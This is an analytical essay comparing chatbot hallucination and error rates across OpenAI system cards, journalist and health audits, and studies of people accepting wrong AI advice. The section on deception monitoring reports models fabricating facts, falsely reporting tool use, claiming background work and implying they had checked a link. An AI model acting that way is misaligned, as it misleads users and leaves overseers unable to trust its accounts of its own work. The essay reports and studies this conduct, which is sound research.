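OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows two error rates. The claim rate is the share of claims that contain any error, and the response rate is the share of responses with at least one major error.

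| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Both GPT-5 models were more accurate than the two models they replaced, which appear below them in the chart. ChatGPT sent most questions to gpt-5-main and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, so a user who asked for a date would usually have got an answer from gpt-5-main, the less accurate of the two. After users reached their usage limit, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller "mini" model, for which the chart has no figures.

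The claim rate is the better guide for a reply that makes only one claim. If that claim is as reliable as the average one, gpt-5-main gets about one such reply in ten wrong. The true figure could be lower, because models tend to make more mistakes as an answer gets longer, or higher, if people who want a single fact tend to ask about obscure things.

### How far to trust the grader

To test the grading model, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the model had extracted. Their assessments matched the model's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

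Agreement of 75% is weaker than it sounds because most claims are correct. A grader that approved every claim from gpt-5-main would agree with a perfect checker about 90% of the time.

The 75% agreement rate also suggests that these claims were not a typical sample. If the grader flags 10 claims in 100 and people flag no more than that, they can disagree on at most 20, so agreement would be at least 80%. So either people flagged many more claims than the grader, or the sample contained more errors than gpt-5-main's ordinary answers. In the second case, agreement on ordinary answers could be higher than 75%.

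An absolute rate such as 9.6% could therefore be off by several percentage points. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same grader checked all of them, though it may have caught a larger share of one model's mistakes than another's.

### Many wrong claims in few responses

The error rate for gpt-5-thinking is almost the same by claim (4.5%) as by response (4.8%), even though each response makes about 7.5 claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one. For gpt-5-main, the same calculation gives 48%, but the reported rate is 11.6%.

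The main reason is probably that the per-response error rate leaves out minor errors. If one in five of gpt-5-main's wrong claims were major, and these occurred independently of each other, about 12% of its responses would contain at least one. For gpt-5-thinking, one in seven would be enough to explain its rate.

Errors may also cluster, as Das and colleagues found in answers about law. If the major errors are concentrated in a few responses, they could make up more than one in five of all errors. But clustering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The chart implies about 63 wrong claims in every 100 responses from gpt-5-main. If all 63 were major, fewer than 12 responses would have to contain them, at an average of more than five each, when an average response makes only six or seven claims.

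These figures give only a range for the share of responses that contain an error of any size. For gpt-5-thinking, the share is at least 4.8%. It can't be more than about 34%, because the model made only about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses. For gpt-5-main, the share is between 11.6% and about 63%.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI repeated the traffic test in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was as accurate as its predecessors or slightly better. With search on, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news.

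The AI news site Aigazine gives the overall figures:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In August, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. By December, its share of wrong claims had fallen by three-quarters, but its share of responses with a major error had risen by half. An update to the model is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the way it extracts and grades claims. For example, a grader that splits each response into more and smaller claims will usually report a lower rate of wrong claims for the same text. The drop from 4.5% in August to 0.8% in December therefore mostly reflects a change of method. Within the December figures,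 GPT-5.2 made about a quarter fewer wrong claims than GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 was worse than both.

The system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra report a different test, in which the new model answers conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

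OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. That is possible because the conversations were difficult, but OpenAI may have meant that incorrect claims were 23% less common.

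The second figure is so small because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. Suppose a model goes from 10 claims per response to 13 while its error rate per claim falls from 10% to 7.7%. If errors are independent, about 65% of its responses would contain at least one error both before and after the change. The lower error rate would help a user who asks for one fact, but would hardly be noticeable to someone who reads a whole response.

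GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, made "substantially fewer" than Sol and improved most at the fastest settings. Both were less likely than their predecessors to repeat the particular error a user had flagged.

Testing on flagged conversations gives new models an advantage. Users flagged them because an older model had failed, so a new model would probably do better on them even if it were no more accurate overall. Like user surveys, flagged conversations leave out the errors that users believed.

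The flagship's results also don't apply to every user, because free and paying users may get different models. In August 2026, free users got a new default model in place of GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users got an updated Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

### Inventions the model seems to know about

OpenAI also searches real traffic for deception, a category that includes fabricated facts and citations. It used a monitoring program to check the reasoning that its models write before they answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

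The 1.6% includes not only invented facts but also answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them, false reports about the use of tools, and claims to be working in the background. But it probably misses many honest mistakes, because when a false date appears as fact in a model's reasoning, nothing there reveals a deception.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and using another model to label the results. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as "very low" but adds that the labelling model is imprecise for this category. An earlier version of the test, which had the same weakness, showed more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected false alarms caused by the removal of personal details from the conversations. For instance, if the name of a user's employer had been removed, a reply that mentioned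 it could look like an invention.

### The Astra figure that changed on launch day

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published hallucination rates of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the page to show that these figures were still there at 3:11 p.m. but had become 2% and 9.4% by 5:20 p.m., when the page was widely available. By the following evening, OpenAI had changed them back.

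An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. That reasonably explains why results vary, but not why this one fell by half and then returned to its original value. Some scores for Anthropic's models also rose, so the changes didn't all favour Astra.

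Noise of a few points matters a great deal when the rate is only 4.2%. In the first version of the page, Sol was about three times as likely as Astra to hallucinate, and in the second, nearly five times. Whether chance could explain the change depends on the number of questions in the test. With 400 questions, a second run could easily differ by two points, but with 5,000 it almost certainly would not. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number. Both models' rates fell by two to three points at the same time, which suggests a change in settings or grading that affected both.

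The test may measure false claims a model makes about itself rather than false facts about the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it as an "internal hallucination benchmark" under alignment, next to tests of whether a model gets around restrictions. The same page describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make false claims about what it could do. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% is almost threefold too, so the two may be the same test. If so, the 4.2% covers statements like the one in Erdal's laptop conversation, where ChatGPT implied that it had checked a link, and not wrong dates or invented quotations.

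### Real conversations checked by people

Outside researchers can't see most ChatGPT conversations, but some collections of chats are public. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports that people checked 800 answers from one of these collections and found hallucinations in 31.4%. The answers, collected as AuthenHallu, come from 400 conversations with two questions and two answers each. They average 134 tokens, or about 100 words.

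The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chats from a website where people tried out and compared models. They date from April to August 2023 and involve 25 models, all now obsolete. Ren and colleagues kept only non-toxic English conversations with exactly two exchanges. They grouped these by subject, dropped the groups that were mostly stories or computer code, and picked the conversations closest to the centre of each remaining group. The sample therefore represents typical questions better than unusual ones.

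Three annotators with computer science degrees labelled the first 200 conversations independently, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so even trained people looking for errors often disagreed about whether an answer contained one. One annotator labelled the other 200 conversations alone.

Ren and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than OpenAI does:

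| Type | Answers | Share of all 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with known facts | 157 | 19.6% |
| Conflicts with the user's request | 85 | 10.6% |
| Conflicts with the rest of the conversation | 9 | 1.1% |

In one answer in the second group, the chatbot described what amphetamine is when the user had asked how to make it. That didn't fulfill the request, but it isn't an invented fact, and many people would call the reply sensible.

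Some of the factual errors are not fabrications either. One model said that an object falling from 100 metres lands with a different amount of energy than it gained by being lifted there. The two amounts are equal if we ignore air resistance, so the model made a mistake in physics. The rate of fabricated claims must therefore be below 19.6%, but we can't tell from the labels how far below.

Hallucinations were most common in conversations about mathematics and numbers and those about dates, times and calendars (60% each), followed by AI models and machine learning (42%). These rates are rough, because the average topic has only about 17 conversations. The rate for dates matters for short answers, since a date is often all the user wants. It may be partly due to 2023 models without tools being unable to know today's date, a problem that search and other tools have since reduced.

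AuthenHallu also gives direct evidence that errors cluster. The 251 answers with errors fell in 163 conversations, so both answers had errors in 88 of them. If errors were independent, we would expect about 39 such conversations.

Ren and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the errors people had marked. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, caught 72% of the bad answers, but 46% of the answers it flagged were fine. Qwen 3 32B, from Alibaba, had the best balance, catching 65% with 37% false alarms. None of the six models tested could search the web, so OpenAI's grader, which can, should do better on factual claims. Still, the results are a reason not to trust an automatic error count unless people have checked it.

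### News answers checked by journalists

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers (*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, 2025).

That figure includes missing context, opinions presented as facts and poor sourcing. Two narrower BBC results are closer to invented facts. Chatbots introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers and dates, in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content. Of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or absent from the article.

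The 13% figure combines altered quotations with invented ones. Readers would easily miss either kind in an answer that links to the BBC, because the link makes the quotation look as if someone has already checked it. A reader who opened the article and searched for the quoted words would quickly find the problem.

Some of the factual errors were outdated rather than invented. ChatGPT and Copilot, for example, said Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon were still in office after both had left. Other errors misrepresented the source. Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service advises people not to start vaping and recommends other ways to stop smoking, but the service does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit.

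The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

Sourcing was the most common fault, with sources missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%, and an answer could have both kinds of fault. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other three assistants, mostly because of its sourcing. The overall figure of 45% counts answers about news with a significant problem of any kind, so it is more than double the rate of serious factual errors. The rate of invented facts must be below 20%, because that figure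 also includes outdated information.

### Health answers and invented references

Tiller and colleagues (2026) found an even higher rate for health questions in an audit in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged half of the 250 answers problematic, including about 20% that were highly problematic.

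"Problematic" means that an answer could plausibly steer a member of the public towards an ineffective treatment or towards harm. A misleading answer can meet that definition without containing a false statement, for example by giving an unproven therapy as much space as a proven one. An answer with a harmless invented date would not be counted as problematic. Tiller and colleagues also worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary health question gets a bad answer.

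Fabrication was clearer in the references. When Tiller and colleagues asked the chatbots for scientific sources, none produced a fully accurate list, and some of the papers listed did not exist. The median reference list scored 40% for completeness, but this score doesn't show how many references were invented, because a real paper with a missing detail also lost marks.

These chatbots are from early 2025, and Illingworth's experience with Claude suggests that wholly invented references have since become much rarer.

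### False stories already in circulation

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. This figure is a count rather than an error rate, and the questions were about subjects on which people were already being misled.

A chatbot that repeats such a claim is passing on someone else's fabrication, as with the April Fool's story about microscopic bees. More worryingly, several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. Evidently, a chatbot may not find a published correction or give it enough weight.

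NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports a similar test from August 2025, in which chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time. A year earlier the rate was about half that, but the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions, whereas in 2025 they answered all of them.

Among only the questions that the chatbots answered, the increase is smaller, from roughly 26% to 35%. Much of the rise therefore came from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites, some created to spread propaganda.

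### Why outside audits find so many more errors

Most of the gap between the European audit's 45% and OpenAI's 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking disappears when we compare similar faults in models from a similar period. The table gives shares of answers, not of claims.

| Check | Period of the answers | Any fault | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 2023 | 31.4% | 19.6% |
| BBC | December 2024 | 51% | 19%, of answers citing the BBC |
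| European Broadcasting Union | mid-2025 | 45% | 20%, major only |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 2025 | not given | 20.6%, major only |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | 2025 | not given | 4.8%, major only |

When the European broadcasters collected their answers, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. In a later test by OpenAI, 20.6% of that model's responses contained major errors, almost the same as the broadcasters' 20%. The 20% figure is lower than the 45% figure mostly because it excludes problems with sourcing and context. The 4.8% figure is lower still because it comes from a newer model that takes longer to reason.

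The close match is partly luck, because the broadcasters combined results from four chatbots and asked only about news, while OpenAI's prompts covered everything people use ChatGPT for. The journalists and OpenAI's grader may also have separated major from minor errors differently. Still, the comparison suggests that OpenAI's figures for 2025 don't greatly understate how often errors occur.

The gap also looks wider because one error rate is per claim and the other is per answer. With search on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims about news were wrong, but the broadcasters marked down a whole answer if any part of it had a serious problem.

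The choice of questions matters most for the health and misinformation tests, because Tiller and colleagues, Full Fact and NewsGuard all looked for subjects on which a chatbot was likely to go wrong. Their results are a better guide to answers about rumours or unproven treatments than to answers about everyday matters, such as how long to boil an egg.

The organizations that measure errors also have their own interests. OpenAI decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and it benefits when a new model looks more accurate than the last. Broadcasters object to the way chatbots use their journalism, and a high error rate strengthens their case. Anyone could ask the broadcasters' questions again, but outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test because it draws on private conversations.

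## Experiments in which people were shown wrong answers

People who can ask a chatbot almost stop saying "I don't know", even on questions where the chatbot is nearly always wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports this finding from five online experiments with 3,132 participants. The experiments also captured errors that people didn't notice, which a survey of users would miss.

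### Six questions about films

All participants got the same six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details online, so a model that has learned mostly from text tends to invent them.

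The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, but participants never saw the model's name. In three separate replies, it described the *Beckham* uniform as blue, as yellow with black trim, and as white with dark blue trim, but the uniform is white and red. Its replies also identified Monica's car as a 2007 Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a 1960 Fiat 600, but she drives a 2008 Toyota Aygo. Each participant saw at most one reply to each question.

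Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as suspending judgment, but they counted a hesitant reply such as "green?" as an answer.

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, some with a button that sent the question to the live model. Those without the button suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who had it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with three stored answers for each question and showed one at random. The 310 people in that study suspended judgment on 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

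Study 2, with 812 people, also measured accuracy and asked participants after each question how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Some participants could win or lose small sums of money. The table gives averages for each group, and the share of wrong answers is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

| Group | Suspended judgment | Correct | Wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
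| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 55% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 89% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 46% | 37.7 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 81% | 73.5 |

Without money at stake, participants got 28 of every 100 questions right on their own and only 10 with AI advice. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, people who would have been right without the advice gave a wrong answer or none.

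People without AI were about 30% confident on average and right 28% of the time, while those with AI were more confident (76%) but right less often (10%). The question about confidence didn't ask for a probability, so the close match among people without AI may be partly luck, but that can't explain the 66-point gap among those with it.

Press reports oversimplified the result. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* understates the rise in confidence, which was about two-and-a-half-fold. It also compares the 44% rate of suspending judgment in Study 1b with the 8% rate in a later experiment, which had different participants and, unlike Study 1b, put money at stake.

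### Ten cents for a right answer

Participants who played for money in Study 2 gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for suspending judgment. Answering therefore earned them money on average only if their chance of being right was above 50%, which is also the break-even point for AA-Omniscience's net score.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people suspend judgment more often and that AI advice would weaken this effect. In Study 2, money had no clear effect on suspending judgment in either group. It did make people ask the AI for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and it raised accuracy in both groups.

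The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten about the money, because the instructions mentioned it only once. They also thought asking for a confidence rating might have encouraged guessing. In Study 3, with 843 people, they therefore repeated the payment rule at every question and dropped the ratings.

| Study 3 group | Suspended judgment | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% |
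| AI, no money | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% |

This time money led people to suspend judgment more often, by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. The difference between 9 and 6 could easily be due to chance, so the predicted interaction between AI and money did not appear. It didn't appear in Studies 2 or 4 either. In relative terms, and contrary to the prediction, money had a larger effect on people with AI, whose rate of suspending judgment more than quadrupled.

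In Study 3, financial incentives raised accuracy only for people with AI, presumably because they ignored more of the bad advice. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. Even so, under the payment rule, the rates in the table imply an average loss of about 36 cents for people with AI and 3 cents for people without it, while anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

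### Advice nobody asked for

Search engines now often show an AI answer whether or not the user wants one. In Study 4, 853 people took part in a version of Study 3 in which the advice appeared automatically beside each question. Without money, the rate of suspending judgment was 35% for people who saw no advice and 1% for people who did. With money, the rates were 39% and 7%, respectively.

Without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27% to 7%, about what people would have scored by copying every answer they saw. One of the 18 stored answers (a green turtle) was on the list of accepted answers, and another (the white uniform with blue trim) partly matched an accepted answer. Someone who copied them all would therefore have got 6% or 11% right on average, depending on how the graders treated the uniform. With money at stake, accuracy was 14%, so some people must have rejected the advice.

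Steven Shaw, who has run similar experiments, warns that showing people an AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). For the film questions, however, Studies 3 and 4 found nearly the same results with and without that choice, probably because people who had it asked for advice on most questions anyway.

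### Limits of the film experiments

The 10% accuracy measures how people respond to bad advice, not how accurate chatbots usually are. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the six questions. All three failed to identify Monica's car but got most of the other questions right. A participant who copied answers from one of these models would have done far better than the people who worked alone.

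The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked anything up. If those playing for money sometimes searched the web, part of their better accuracy came from searching rather than from doubting the advice.

The low pay may have made the effect larger. Participants received a basic fee of 30 pence, so they had good reason to finish quickly, and accepting an answer on the screen is quicker than trying to remember a film. Some may also have taken the AI button as a hint that the researchers wanted them to use it. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own medication has more reason to be careful than these participants did.

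All six questions were about films, and nearly all the advice was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect with other subjects, but note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

### Puzzles people could have worked out

The film experiments don't show whether people would catch an error they could find by thinking, because a person who can't remember a uniform can't work out its colour. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with 1,372 people and seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

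In the main experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
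| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with a correct chatbot than with no chatbot, and about 15 points lower with a wrong one. These figures include problems for which people never opened the chat, since they opened it only a little more than half the time. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. So at most 20% of their answers after wrong advice were correct, compared with 46% for people who had no chatbot.

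The 80% figure overstates the influence of the advice, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong, so some of those counted as following wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which they define as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, to support one's own reasoning. Across their experiments, they classified 73% of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot as surrender. But they counted every case in which the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer, including any in which the person read the explanation carefully and missed the flaw. The experiments therefore show clearly that people accept wrong answers,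 but are weaker evidence that they do so with little thought.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

A second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without AI, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. People with the time limit consulted the chatbot about as often as people without one and followed its wrong advice at about the same rate (72% and 75%).

Among people under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71% when its advice was right and 12% when its advice was wrong. People working alone with unlimited time reached 47%.

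A third experiment, with 450 people, tested pay and feedback together. Some participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 88%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

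Pay and feedback did not remove the harm. People who received both solved 46% of the problems correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but 64% when they had no chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback, because nobody received only one of them. In the film experiments, participants received only pay and the improvement was smaller, but the questions were so different that the comparison is weak.

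People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes. In the laboratory experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. They were about a quarter as high for each standard deviation increase in scores on a short test of reasoning ability. Reasoning ability was a less consistent predictor than trust. It didn't predict who followed the chatbot in the experiment with the time limit, but it did when Shaw and Nave combined all their data.

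### Four wrong answers in a row

People who use the same chatbot many times might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student, and students learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer to a question they felt unsure about.

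In the last discussion, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of its students, and the one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the researchers had chosen a question on which each student was unsure. The students in the second group had noticed the errors, and rated how often their assistant said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7.

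Jones and colleagues found that people who received no feedback did not learn which assistant to trust. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. Someone who asks a chatbot for an unfamiliar date is usually in the same position, because nothing later shows them that the date was wrong.

The assistant in these experiments was trying to persuade people and could argue over several messages. A one-line hint with the same answer was much less persuasive. This suggests that a false date given alone, such as "March 1870", is easier to resist than one backed by an argument, at least for people who have already given their own answer. In the film experiments, participants had not committed to an answer, and one or two sentences of advice were enough to sway them.

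People may accept wrong advice from any source that sounds confident, and neither the film experiments nor the puzzles included a human adviser for comparison. Jones and colleagues compared AI advice with human advice and found that people trusted the AI's advice 83% of the time and other participants' advice 65%. Part of the effect would therefore probably occur with a human adviser too.

### When accepting answers is sensible

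Accepting a chatbot's answers can be reasonable. If most of them are right, doing so saves time and often improves accuracy. Shaw and Nave themselves call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational", and according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

Their results support the objection more strongly than the name "surrender" suggests. In the laboratory experiment, people with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If each happened half the time, their average would be 51%, which is still better than the 46% that people managed alone. A chatbot that is right with probability *p* improves on working alone if

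71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) > 45.8

which is true whenever *p* is above about 36%. The calculation assumes that people would use a less reliable chatbot in the same way, and these problems are unusually hard for people. But it shows that someone can accept many wrong answers and still be better off overall.

The film experiments also leave open whether participants were delegating sensibly when they relied on the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they couldn't have been, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and anyone who had found chatbots right about most things would have had some reason to believe this one too.

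### What it costs to find an error

Checking every answer can also take more time than it is worth. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and each check takes two minutes, Illingworth's estimate for opening a source and looking up a figure. A user then has to check an average of 20 answers to find one error, which takes 40 minutes. In general, if a share *q* of answers is wrong and each check takes *t* minutes, finding one error takes an average of *t*/*q* minutes.

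| Wrong answers | Cost per error found, 2-minute checks | Cost per error found, 10-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5% | 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

These figures assume that a check always finds the error. If it finds only four out of five, the 40 minutes become 50.

Checking is worth the time if an unnoticed error would do more harm than the loss of 40 minutes. A wrong answer about a film uniform usually wouldn't. A wrong dose of medicine easily could, and so could an invented source in a report used to justify closing schools. The harm often falls on someone other than the person who saved two minutes by not checking, so users may check less than they should even if they correctly weigh the consequences for themselves.

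*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) builds a mathematical model of the choice of whether to check an answer. In one example, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an existing error and 10 minutes to correct it, while missing it loses 600 minutes later. Finding the error therefore saves 590 minutes, and checking saves time on average whenever the error rate is above 5/590, or 0.85%. By the same rule, if 5% of answers are wrong and each check takes two minutes, checking saves time on average when finding an error saves more than 40 minutes.

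A user also has to know the error rate for their own kind of question, which a general test score doesn't give. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checks in a row without an error to be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.85%. By the same method, it takes 59 to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%. At two minutes per check, a user would need about two hours to complete those 59 checks before they could safely stop, and they would have to start again for a different kind of question.

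In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Across five experiments with 731 participants, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation made them easier to check and when a right answer paid more. Explanations made no difference in an easy maze, where they saved little effort. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

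The effort of searching explains some of the behaviour in the film experiments. Participants playing for money gained 20 cents by turning a wrong answer into a right one. Even if a two-minute search always did this, it would pay only $6 an hour, so it was reasonable not to search. But effort doesn't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", since saying it took no time and would have saved them money.

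### Why misplaced confidence is still a fault

Confidence better explains why people chose to answer. In Study 2, participants with AI advice and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, and the scoring rule made answering worthwhile if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Answering was therefore sensible given what they believed, but they were right only 17% of the time.

Someone whose chatbot is right 95% of the time should be about 95% confident in a typical answer. But users rely on how certain an answer feels to decide what to check, so high confidence becomes a problem when wrong answers feel as certain as right ones.

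Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 about obscure details and 90 about familiar things. Three of the obscure answers and two of the familiar ones are wrong. Checking all 100 takes 200 minutes, or 40 minutes per error. Checking only the obscure answers takes 20 minutes, or about 7 minutes per error. Finding the other two errors would take 90 minutes each. Selective checking can therefore work very well, but a user who feels sure of an invented answer about an obscure film will probably not check it.

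There is some evidence that AI advice weakens this feeling of doubt. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with the chatbot were 82% confident on average, and they were no less confident when it was wrong than when it was right, though answers given with higher confidence were still somewhat more likely to be correct. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy among people who chose to ask for AI advice, but no such change in a second experiment that showed people the advice without their asking. Confidence also didn't predict whether people verified an answer, so they may not always check one even when they rightly doubt it.

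Trusting an AI too much can also appear to save time. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%, but loses 33.5 minutes once the effects of missed errors are included. A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking, so in this model trusting too little wastes much less time than trusting too much.

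## Whether tone, warnings and check buttons change what people notice

People mostly check the answers they doubt, so anything that makes an answer seem more or less doubtful can change which errors they catch. In experiments, a friendly tone made false answers more believable, and a general warning helped people spot them only slightly. Marking the sentences that might be wrong helped more, at least when the marks were accurate.

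### Ginger and chemotherapy

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The answer came in either a more or a less conversational style, and each person then rated how credible it was.

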